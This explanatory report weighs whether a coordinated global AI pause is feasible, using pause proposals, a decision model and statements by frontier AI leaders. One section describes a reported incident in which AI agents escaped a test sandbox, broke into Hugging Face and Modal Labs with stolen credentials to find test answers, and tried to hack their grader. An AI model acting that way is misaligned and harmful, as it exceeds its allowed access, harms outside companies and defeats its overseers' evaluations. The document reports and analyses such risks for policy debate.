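# Whether a Global AI Pause Is Feasible, and How Far That Question Divides People Who Agree on the Risk

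## What is a global AI pause, and who has called for one?

A global AI pause is a halt by all the leading companies and states to the development of AI systems more capable than today's. It would last for a set time or until some condition is met. No such pause has taken effect. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when an open letter called for AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Since then, campaigners have revived it in petitions, draft treaties and bills. Most of them fear that advanced AI could slip out of human control or help someone build weapons capable of mass killing. Many people who build advanced AI share that fear, and some rate the danger about as high as the campaigners do.

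### Pauses, slowdowns and conditional promises

A slowdown, unlike a pause, reduces the rate at which AI capabilities improve without stopping the work. People in the industry often call it pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would spend longer on each model to align it (make it act as its developers intend) and guard it against misuse. For example, a company that could release a markedly better model every four months would be slowing down if it spent eight months on each, and pausing if it trained nothing stronger than its present model until next January.

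A pause is unilateral when one company or country stops while others continue. Anthropic provided a small example in November 2026. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data. Amodei wanted the time to improve alignment and tighten security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. The pause was narrow because it delayed only one stage of work on one model and left Anthropic's existing products on the market.

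In a coordinated pause, all the leading companies and states stop together. For example, the United States, China and every other country with a leading AI company might agree that from 1 March nobody will train a model more capable than those now in use, and that each will let the others' inspectors into its data centres. Such an agreement would need verification, a way for each party to check that the others comply. It would also need durability, which is how long an agreement holds before it lapses or somebody evades or abandons it.

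A conditional commitment is a promise to pause if the other leading developers verifiably do the same. For instance, a company might announce that it will stop training stronger models once inspectors confirm that its rivals have stopped. The promise is easy to make because it requires little of the company while its rivals continue, but that also limits what it achieves by itself. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander suggested a version for governments, in which they would open negotiations on a pause treaty and sign only if enough other countries did. On that reasoning, the claim that China will never agree is not a reason to avoid negotiations.

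### What a pause would restrict

A pause would mainly affect frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Most proposals would leave smaller companies and ordinary uses of AI alone.

Pause proposals have usually used compute to define which models they cover. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, measured in operations. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) noted that most researchers considered the total computation in a training run a good proxy for how powerful the resulting model is. A pause could therefore apply to every training run above some threshold. Another advantage of compute is that it depends on physical chips. A government can count the chips at home and withhold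 them from other countries through export controls, the legal limits on selling AI chips and chip-making equipment abroad.

However, compute becomes a weaker proxy for ability over time. Training methods grow more efficient every year, as Alexander pointed out, so a model of a given ability needs less and less compute, and a fixed threshold catches fewer of the models it was meant to cover. Developers can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities with less compute.

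Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, makes the timing of a pause more important. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to Fortune (2026), and its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. That is still some way from a system that designs and trains its own successor unaided. But if AI research speeds up similarly, a government that takes two years to negotiate a treaty may find that the models it set out to restrict are long out of date.

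A catastrophe estimate, or p(doom) in slang, is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. Scribner (2026) collected several in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Musk has put the figure at around 20%, Amodei at 10–25%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, at 10–20%. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy gives 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers such a disaster much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

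These numbers are less reliable than their precision suggests. As Scribner explained, some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society, so two people who both answer 15% may have different events in mind. There is also no scientific method for arriving at the figure, and Hinton told CNN that anybody who offers one is "really just making a wild guess". People with similar estimates therefore agree roughly that the danger is serious, but perhaps on little else.

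### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the strongest model on the market, only days earlier. The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", which makes it a coordinated pause in the sense above. If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The letter has drawn 31,810 signatures.

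The institute's staff argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. They cited a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA over possible hazards and then, at the 1975 Asilomar conference, agreed on rules under which the research could continue. The staff also thought that the companies would themselves like a pause but kept going because of competitive pressure, which a public commitment by all of them would relieve. If so, the obstacle was coordination, not a disagreement about the risk between the people racing to build AI and the letter's signatories.

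Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* gathered critics' replies within days. The veteran AI researcher Andrew Ng saw no realistic way to stop every team without government intervention, which he thought would be terrible policy. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, part of an industry-funded think tank, warned that a pause would let China gain an advantage. The linguist Emily Bender called the letter "dripping with #AIHype" and did not accept that the models were powerful enough to need a pause. Only some of these objections concerned feasibility, and Ng would have opposed even a workable moratorium.

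The pause never came. Nor, it turned out, did many of the signatories much want that particular pause.

### The debate of September 2023

Six months after the letter, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism, an organisation with long-standing ties to people who worry about human extinction, hosted an online debate about pausing AI. Everyone who took part thought AI was dangerous, but according to Alexander's survey of the debate, they could not agree on what a pause was, whether one was possible or whether it would help.

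The participants did share a general idea of how a pause would work. Governments would ban models above some level, such as those trained with more compute than GPT-4, and would enforce the ban at home by monitoring high-performance chips. They would put pressure on countries that didn't join by banning chip exports to them and using the kind of diplomacy used to prevent nuclear proliferation. Alexander sorted the participants' views on such a scheme into five positions.

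The Simple Pause is the letter's proposal, a halt for six months or somewhat longer. West's organisers could find nobody to defend it, though many participants had signed the letter. Companies would probably need six months to prepare for their next large training run anyway. Another problem was compute overhang. Chips keep improving during a pause, so when it ends companies can make in one jump the progress they would otherwise have made gradually, with less chance to find and fix faults. The companies most likely to obey a weakly enforced pause are also those that care most about safety, and they would then fall behind the rest.

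Supporters of a Surgical Pause want a short halt just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers would have the most advanced models to study. Its length would depend on how far ahead the leading companies were. If Western companies were two years ahead of China, they could in principle stop for just under two years and still finish first. A single leading company could pause without a treaty, although coordination would allow a longer pause. But perhaps nobody will know when AI is about to become dangerous, or how large the lead is. Amodei has similarly argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models available then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of later ones.

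David Manheim argued for what Alexander called a Regulatory Pause. Development of the strongest models would stop until governments set up an agency, like the US Food and Drug Administration, to test new models for dangerous abilities and readily approve small ones. The plan depends on the tests working. Anyone who expects a sufficiently clever AI to deceive its examiners, or to do harm from inside the test environment, has reason to go further and ask for a Total Stop, which Rob Bensinger defended. Alexander doubted that even a Total Stop could last forever, since better chips and methods would eventually let people train powerful models on ordinary computers, but he could imagine it lasting a few decades.

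Nora Belrose argued against any pause. Belrose expected illegal laboratories to spring up, the least cautious researchers to move their work to countries outside the agreement, and those countries to use the pause to leap ahead. Belrose also thought that alignment research was going fairly well and that a pause would disrupt it by depriving researchers of advanced models. Perfect inspections would address the worry about illegal laboratories but not the one about alignment research.

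Manheim concluded that nearly all the differences were in people's predictions, and very few in their values. That only loosely fits the idea that feasibility divides the camps, because the prediction Manheim singled out was about alignment. People who expected alignment to go well opposed pausing. Holly Elmore, who was leading protests for a pause, told Alexander by email that activists like her mostly wanted a long pause, during which alignment research might succeed or regulation might take hold, and people would at least stay alive if alignment proved impossible.

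### The Statement on Superintelligence

The next large public call, launched by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, had no fixed term. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead.

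The signatories are an unusually mixed group. The institute's announcement of the campaign, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names Hinton and his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio alongside the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. It also cites a poll for the institute in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The statement's site has shown 71,390 signatures, while the institute's list of open letters has shown 134,015.

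The statement is milder than the 2023 letter in one respect, because companies could keep building models stronger than today's as long as they stopped short of superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". But it is much more demanding in another respect, because the prohibition has no end date and a lasting scientific dispute would keep it in force. The text is a single sentence, with no provision for enforcing the prohibition or detecting breaches. Its brevity probably helped hold the coalition together, but it also allowed people who would disagree about every practical step to sign.

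In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI developers wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not ask for a slowdown.

By autumn the heads of leading companies were asking for a pause. On 12 September Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's call for pacing within nine hours of its publication, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

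### Feasibility as the explanation

Hinton and Amodei give overlapping estimates of the risk of catastrophe, but Hinton signed the call for a prohibition, while Amodei runs Anthropic, a frontier developer. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". A few days later, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), he said a temporary halt could be worth considering if the other major countries joined, but doubted that such an agreement would last.

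Such remarks suggest that people with similar estimates of catastrophic risk disagree about a pause because they disagree about whether a durable, verifiable international slowdown is achievable. People who think it is will regard further frontier development as a needless gamble. Those who think it is not will expect a pause to hand the technology to whoever refuses to stop, and may conclude that careful developers should stay ahead. If this explanation is correct, good evidence about inspection methods, or about what China and the United States would sign, should change minds in both camps. Amodei's use of the word "undesirable" in his essay is a reason to suspect that such evidence would not persuade everyone.

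## How can the same risk estimate lead to opposite strategies?

Two people can agree that AI carries a 25% risk of catastrophe and still choose opposite strategies, because they can disagree about whether trying for a pause would lower that risk. The answer depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed and how bad things would be if it failed. A small model with illustrative numbers makes this reasoning explicit.

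### The threshold for campaigning

Imagine a careful AI company that would rather nobody built dangerous models, but thinks its own are safer than its rivals'. It can keep building and try to stay ahead, or it can stop and campaign for a coordinated pause. The choice depends on four quantities:

- B, the risk of catastrophe if the company builds and no pause comes
- P, the risk under a durable pause
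- F, the risk after a failed attempt at a pause
- p, the chance that the attempt succeeds

F will usually be higher than B, because by the time a pause breaks, the careful company has fallen behind and its rivals may be able to advance faster than before.

If the company builds, the risk is B. If it campaigns, the risk is P when the attempt succeeds and F when it fails, which averages out at pP + (1 − p)F. Campaigning is therefore safer when

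pP + (1 − p)F < B.

The left side is the same as F − p(F − P), so the condition becomes

p > (F − B) / (F − P).

Campaigning for a pause makes sense only if the chance of success is above a threshold. That threshold is the extra risk from campaigning and failing, compared with building, divided by the difference in risk between failure and success.

Suppose the risk is 25% if AI is built without a pause campaign (B), 5% if a campaign succeeds (P) and 35% if it fails (F). Campaigning then lowers the risk only if its chance of success is above 10/30, or 33%. An optimist who gives a pause a 50% chance should campaign, because that brings the risk down to 20%. A sceptic who gives it a 10% chance should build, because campaigning would raise the risk to 32%. The two agree on all three risks and choose opposite strategies only because they disagree about how likely a pause is.

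Now suppose a failed attempt does less damage, so that F is 27%. The threshold falls to 2/22, or about 9%, and the sceptic should switch to campaigning despite being no more hopeful about a pause. Campaigning lowers the risk only from 25% to 24.8%, though, so the sceptic would hardly feel strongly about it. If F equals B, a failed attempt does no harm, and any chance of success justifies campaigning.

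### The cost of failure

The harm from a failed attempt therefore matters as much as feasibility. Evidence that China would sign a treaty could persuade the sceptic, but evidence that a collapsed treaty would do little harm might work just as well. The optimist could also be persuaded. If F were 50%, the threshold would be 56%, and a pause with a 50% chance of success would not be worth attempting.

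The harm a failed pause can do depends partly on how high the risk already was. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises the concern that the compute overhang from a slowdown would make any later race much faster. That would add little risk for somebody who already thinks extinction is 99% likely, but could add a lot for somebody who puts it at 10%. If a successful pause would bring the risk down to 5%, a person who starts from 99% needs only about a 1% chance of success to justify campaigning, because failure can raise the risk to at most 100%. A person who starts from 10% and expects a failed attempt to raise the risk to 30% would need an 80% chance.

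This helps explain why some campaigners are doubtful about a pause. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that in July 2026 published Plan A, a proposal for a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising his podcast interview that month, reported that the team that wrote the plan put the chance of it or something like it happening at 5–20%. That range is similar to what the sceptic in the example would estimate. But Kokotajlo also thinks it more likely than not that AIs would turn on us under current conditions, and puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under Plan A.

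If "more likely than not" means 60%, the model gives Kokotajlo a reason to campaign at p = 20% as long as F is below about 71%. At p = 5%, F would have to be below about 62%, which leaves very little room for a failed attempt to do damage. (The 5–20% range also includes the possibility that nobody seriously tries, so the chance of success given a serious attempt should be higher.)

A campaign for a pause can also fail in different ways. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) simulated a leading country and a rival six months behind it, using assumed inputs that include a 75% risk from the leader's own development at full speed. The probability of catastrophe was 80% if both countries raced and 7% if both paused for 24 months. If a campaign for such a mutual pause failed but left the leader pausing alone for 12 months while its safety research continued, the probability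 would be 29%. In that case F is lower than B, and campaigning is worthwhile whatever the chance of success.

If the campaign instead left the leader with a monthly limit on risk while the rival kept racing, the probability would rise to 97%, because the limit slows the leader most in the late stage, when the models are most dangerous. The threshold would then be 17/90, or 19%. All these figures assume that the danger from both countries ends when the first one reaches the final level of capability. If each country remains dangerous until it reaches that level itself, the risk with a 24-month mutual pause is 79% rather than 7%.

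### Building and campaigning at once

In the model, the company must choose between building and campaigning, but many people can do both. More than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* without leaving their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, inspired a proposal in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The proposed law would require companies either to use a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 25%, for safety research and publish the results, or to donate that compute to safety nonprofits.

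A company that keeps building while it campaigns does not fall behind if negotiations fail, so F stays close to B and the threshold falls almost to zero. A conditional commitment has the same advantage. Feasibility therefore divides people only when a company cannot both campaign and build.

Doubts about feasibility can explain why a company keeps building while it waits for a treaty, but not why it would argue against one. A company that opposes even a treaty its rivals would sign must have some other reason. It may expect the treaty to take effect and then collapse, which would do more damage than failed negotiations, or it may think a successful pause would not be worth much.

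In some cases, people do have to choose between strategies. A company that stops training cannot also stay at the frontier, and an employee who thinks the work speeds up the race may feel unable to campaign against it from the inside. An employee who resigns gains the freedom to speak but gives up any influence over how the company builds its next model.

### How much one actor can change

Few people can decide alone whether the world attempts a pause, so what matters to each of them is how much their own effort raises p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. If an attempt will go ahead anyway, the risk falls by the increase in p multiplied by (F − P), which is 30 percentage points in the first example.

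Suppose an engineer who joined a campaign could raise p, the chance of success, by 0.01 percentage points, which would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.003 points. If the same engineer could lower the risk by 0.005 points by improving safety at a frontier developer, staying there would be the better choice, even if the engineer thought a pause quite likely. The head of a leading company who could raise p by five points would lower the risk by 1.5 points, and so would have much more reason to campaign. People can therefore agree on all four quantities and still choose different strategies because their skills or influence differ.

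Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation bought ten years for safety work, and at 75% if hardly anybody tried to prevent it. Despite this difference, Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into two plans less ambitious than an international agreement. In one, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety work. In the other, a small team inside a company does what it can with little institutional support. This is reasonable if an extra person can do more to improve a company's safety work than to bring about a treaty.

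The kind of campaigning also matters. An activist who persuades governments to attempt a pause they would otherwise have ignored makes things worse if p is below the threshold. An engineer who invents a better way to inspect data centres raises p, which helps any attempt that takes place, so even the sceptic who decides to build has a good reason to fund inspection research.

### What a successful pause would be worth

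So far, the model has set the risk after a successful pause at 5%. But a pause makes AI safer only if researchers use the time well. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the productivity of safety research as the main unknown, because nobody has measured how much risk a month of it removes. In the paper's scenario, a company that devoted all its compute to safety research would halve the risk from an AI model of a given ability every 2.9 months. If the research were half as productive, each halving would take nearly six months.

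Suppose the optimist comes to believe that a pause would lower the risk only from 25% to 20%. With F at 35%, the threshold rises from 33% to 67%. The optimist should now build, even though they still think a pause has an even chance of succeeding.

The model has also ignored whatever good AI would have done in the meantime. Call this cost D, and measure it as the number of percentage points of catastrophe risk that a person would accept to avoid the delay. A successful pause then costs P + D instead of P, and if a failed attempt causes no delay, the threshold becomes

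p > (F − B) / (F − P − D).

With the original numbers and D at 10 points, the threshold is 50% and the optimist is indifferent. Once D reaches 20 points, which is the difference between B and P, even a pause that is certain to succeed is not worth having, so feasibility no longer matters. Amodei describes a pause as undesirable as well as infeasible, which would make sense if he thought D was large or that a pause would not reduce the risk by much.

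In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for a large D. He considers only the interests of people already alive and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. On this view, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In the simplest calculation, someone who has 40 years left without superintelligence, and who expects 400 if it goes well and immediate death if it goes badly, breaks even at a 90% risk of death.

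That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but a pause only postpones it. A little over 60 million people die each year, or about 0.75% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, which is a generous assumption, each year of delay loses as many present lives as 0.75 percentage points of extinction risk. A ten-year pause would then have a D of 7.5 points and raise the threshold from 33% to 44%. That is a substantial increase, but the optimist would still campaign. Bostrom's models are more detailed and also count improvements in the quality of life, which make delay worse. Under many settings, they favour moving quickly to highly capable AI and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, which concerns F.

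People who give weight to future generations will generally put D much lower, because a decade's delay takes little from a future that might last many thousands of years, while extinction takes all of it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* estimates that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival might accept a higher one. But concern for one's own life does not always favour speed. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances, partly because he is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

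Supporters of Plan A also dispute how much would be lost in a slowdown. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander expects the plan to deliver cancer cures by 2035, since it would let AI reach the level of top human experts before pausing. He thinks the delay should probably last decades, not centuries, because a longer delay leaves more time for a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that advanced AI might have prevented, and P starts to rise again.

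### People with similar estimates

Amodei and Hinton are the obvious pair to compare. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that on 17 September 2025 Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they would go "really, really well". He was asked for the chance that AI destroys humanity, but his answer could also cover disasters that most people survive. Three months earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had reported his p(doom) as 10–25%. Hinton's estimate of 10–20% is for human extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

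The two estimates are similar in size but cover different events, since extinction is narrower than things going really badly. If part of Amodei's 25% is for lesser disasters, his figure for extinction would be lower, perhaps below Hinton's. So Hinton, who signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, may simply be more worried than Amodei, who is building towards it. In any case, both figures correspond at most to B, and neither shows what the two men think about p, P or F.

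Hubinger and Jacob Coxon make a closer pair, because both worked at Anthropic and publicly agreed about the danger. Coxon resigned in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted Hubinger's reply that Coxon was correct. Coxon gave no percentage, but Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

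Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, while Coxon left the industry, though leaving a company is not the same as campaigning for a pause. Coxon's account of why colleagues stay is close to the sceptic's reasoning. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he said researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. CTech quoted him as saying that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but "are locked in a race". Coxon also objected to private companies making such a decision alone. That objection is about who has the right to take the risk, which the formula does not include.

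Musk, who put the risk of AI destroying humanity as high as 20%, has given a reason for building AI that is unrelated to treaties. He said in July 2025 that even if the outcome was not going to be good, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

The most detailed pause proposals tend to give estimates well above Amodei's. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives an illustrative 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover if development continues at full speed, and around 40% if the United States regulates its own companies while staying ahead of China. A takeover need not kill everyone, so this is a different event again.

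Still, differing definitions alone probably don't explain the gap between 25% and 75%, and that gap affects how much feasibility matters. If P is 5% and a failed attempt adds ten points to the risk, someone who starts from 25% needs a 33% chance of success to justify campaigning, while someone who starts from 75% needs only 12.5%.

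## What have the heads of frontier companies said about whether a pause could work?

In January 2026, Amodei thought that stopping AI development was out of the question. By December he thought a global pause was very unlikely but worth trying for. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI also came to support slowing down during the year, though they have mostly wanted everyone to slow down together. Nearly all their statements are conditional on someone else acting first.

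### January and February 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, is untenable. He argued that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian states would continue, and nothing could force them to halt. According to Quartz, the essay's thesis is that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down, because the prize is so large.

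Amodei still warned in the essay that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". But he wanted governments to intervene as lightly as possible, because regulation can destroy economic value and binds people who doubt the risks, who might turn out to be right. He thought much stronger action would require stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" and enough detail about the danger to write rules that address it. He saw a decent chance that the world would eventually reach that point.

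In January, then, Amodei objected to a halt both because nobody could enforce it and because the evidence did not yet justify it. That summer, he thought events at American companies had supplied the evidence, though those events could not make a halt easier to enforce.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos the same month, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too. He said he thought so. The question left out the hard part, which is that nobody in his position can know that. In terms of the model in the previous section, Hassabis was saying that a successful pause would be worth its drawbacks, without saying how likely one was.

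On 12 February, Amodei similarly told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, in *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.*, that he was open to a mutual slowdown if the parties could verify it. That is compatible with his January essay, in which he doubted that anyone could make authoritarian states stop but did not doubt that it would be good if they did.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected the premise that AI was dangerous enough to slow down. In June 2025 he told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and that AI should be developed in the open to be safe. In January 2026 he complained on a podcast that talk of the end of the world was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer. If he is right, a pause would do harm even if every country observed it, so evidence about treaties or inspections should not change his mind.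 Nvidia sells the chips used to train most frontier models and would lose a great deal from a pause. But Amodei and Altman also have a commercial interest in what they recommend, and Huang's argument should be judged on whether more investment makes AI safer.

### Anthropic's conditional promise

In June 2026 Anthropic made a conditional commitment to pause, published in *When AI builds itself*, a paper by Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The paper is about recursive self-improvement, and most of it describes how much of Anthropic's own research its Claude models could already do.

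In one test, Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about three times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach four times.

Choosing what to work on was harder for the models. Favaro and Clark took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In another 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the models could often help catch a researcher's mistakes, but they could not yet replace a researcher's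 judgement.

Favaro and Clark did not think full recursive self-improvement was inevitable, but they worried that if it came, small faults in today's models could compound as each model built the next, until people lost control. They wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that alignment research and institutions could catch up. If developers had systems for checking on each other, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

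"We expect that we would" is weaker than "we will", and the condition is hard to meet. Several well-resourced companies in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Favaro and Clark thought all of this was possible in principle, and cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites. But the infrastructure and trust behind such treaties took decades to build, and they did not think there would be that much time with AI.

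Favaro and Clark also wrote that a single company could pause at once, but that this "accomplishes much less" because it would change which company was in front without bringing governments and the public into the decision. This is a milder objection than the usual one, that a careful company's pause would hand the lead to a reckless competitor, although they did make that point about slowdowns in general.

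According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic was the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter, said in its *Statement* (2026) that Anthropic was urging companies to consider slowing down or pausing, and compared the appeal to that letter. But the letter had asked companies to stop within days, whereas Anthropic was offering to help build a mechanism for pausing later.

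Amodei's own proposals that month were more modest still. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and thought more aggressive regulation might be necessary later. In July, in a statement for Anthropic on open-weights models (those whose weights anybody can download), he wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese Communist Party would need to agree to it. Six months earlier he had seen no way to make authoritarian states stop, and he still didn't claim to see one. But he thought agreement on this smaller measure "may actually be possible", because keeping AI from helping people build biological weapons is in China's interest too.

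### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and attacked other companies. Nolan (2026) describes the incident in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, in a sealed environment. The models found a previously unknown vulnerability and used it to reach the open internet. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, where they looked for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own work. The agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs.

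Nobody had asked the models to attack either company. They attacked because theft was a way to get a higher score. For anyone waiting for concrete evidence of danger, this was much better than an argument about hypothetical future systems.

Altman, whom Axios described as a leading proponent of AI acceleration, said a security breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training and was the first he had felt "viscerally". He then said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", because society needed time to protect itself as models reached new levels of ability. On 29 July he told reporters on Capitol Hill that pacing was "in everyone's interest" and that he had discussed the need for it with White House officials.

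The incident also tested OpenAI's promise to halt development if it reaches the "critical" level of risk defined in its safety policy, and to resume only once its controls have improved. Several outside experts told Fortune that the incident may have reached that level, but OpenAI did not confirm that it had. A promise of this kind does not depend on what rivals do, so it avoids the problem of verifying compliance with a treaty. Its weakness is that the company that would have to stop also decides whether it has reached the threshold.

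Amodei later cited the incident as one of two things that had changed his mind. He was disturbed that the agents, acting as a group, had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6–12 months an equally misaligned group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He did not blame OpenAI alone, because similar but less severe incidents had occurred at other companies, including Anthropic.

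### The staff letter

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a request for tools the world could use to slow AI down. More than 1,200 people signed it within a day, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan.

Support was uneven. The blogger known as thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced a count from the evening of publication, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

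| Company | Signatories | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Senior people were more likely to sign than these percentages suggest, but over 90% of staff at each company had not signed. Nobody prominent from Musk's company was on the list.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. In its endorsement, OpenAI said that at some point AI might be accelerating so quickly that the world would have to pace it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". He said they wanted only the option of slowing down and support from somebody outside the companies when the time came.

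Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a deadly race and had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, and should prepare for both. Another OpenAI employee signed despite opposing a stop, and promised to fight to keep a pause from lasting forever. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for it. He also thought an agreement could begin with just the United States and China.

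Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, complained that the letter's wording hid the size of the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapsing, somebody would close it at once. But a letter calling for a halt to AI development would have lost many of these signatories, and thezvi thought the vagueness was deliberate and correct. Kokotajlo became more optimistic about how the world would handle AI because so many people at frontier companies were willing to sign.

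Axios described the companies' position as a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both stopped. If that description were complete, a company's commitment to pause if its rivals did would be worthless, because the company would break it as soon as they stopped.

However, Hassabis and Anthropic have indicated that they would stop if everyone else did. If they mean it, their situation is closer to what game theorists call a stag hunt. Each hunter would rather help catch a stag than catch a hare alone, but will go after the stag only if confident that the others will too. The companies lack that confidence now, but a pause could hold once they all had it.

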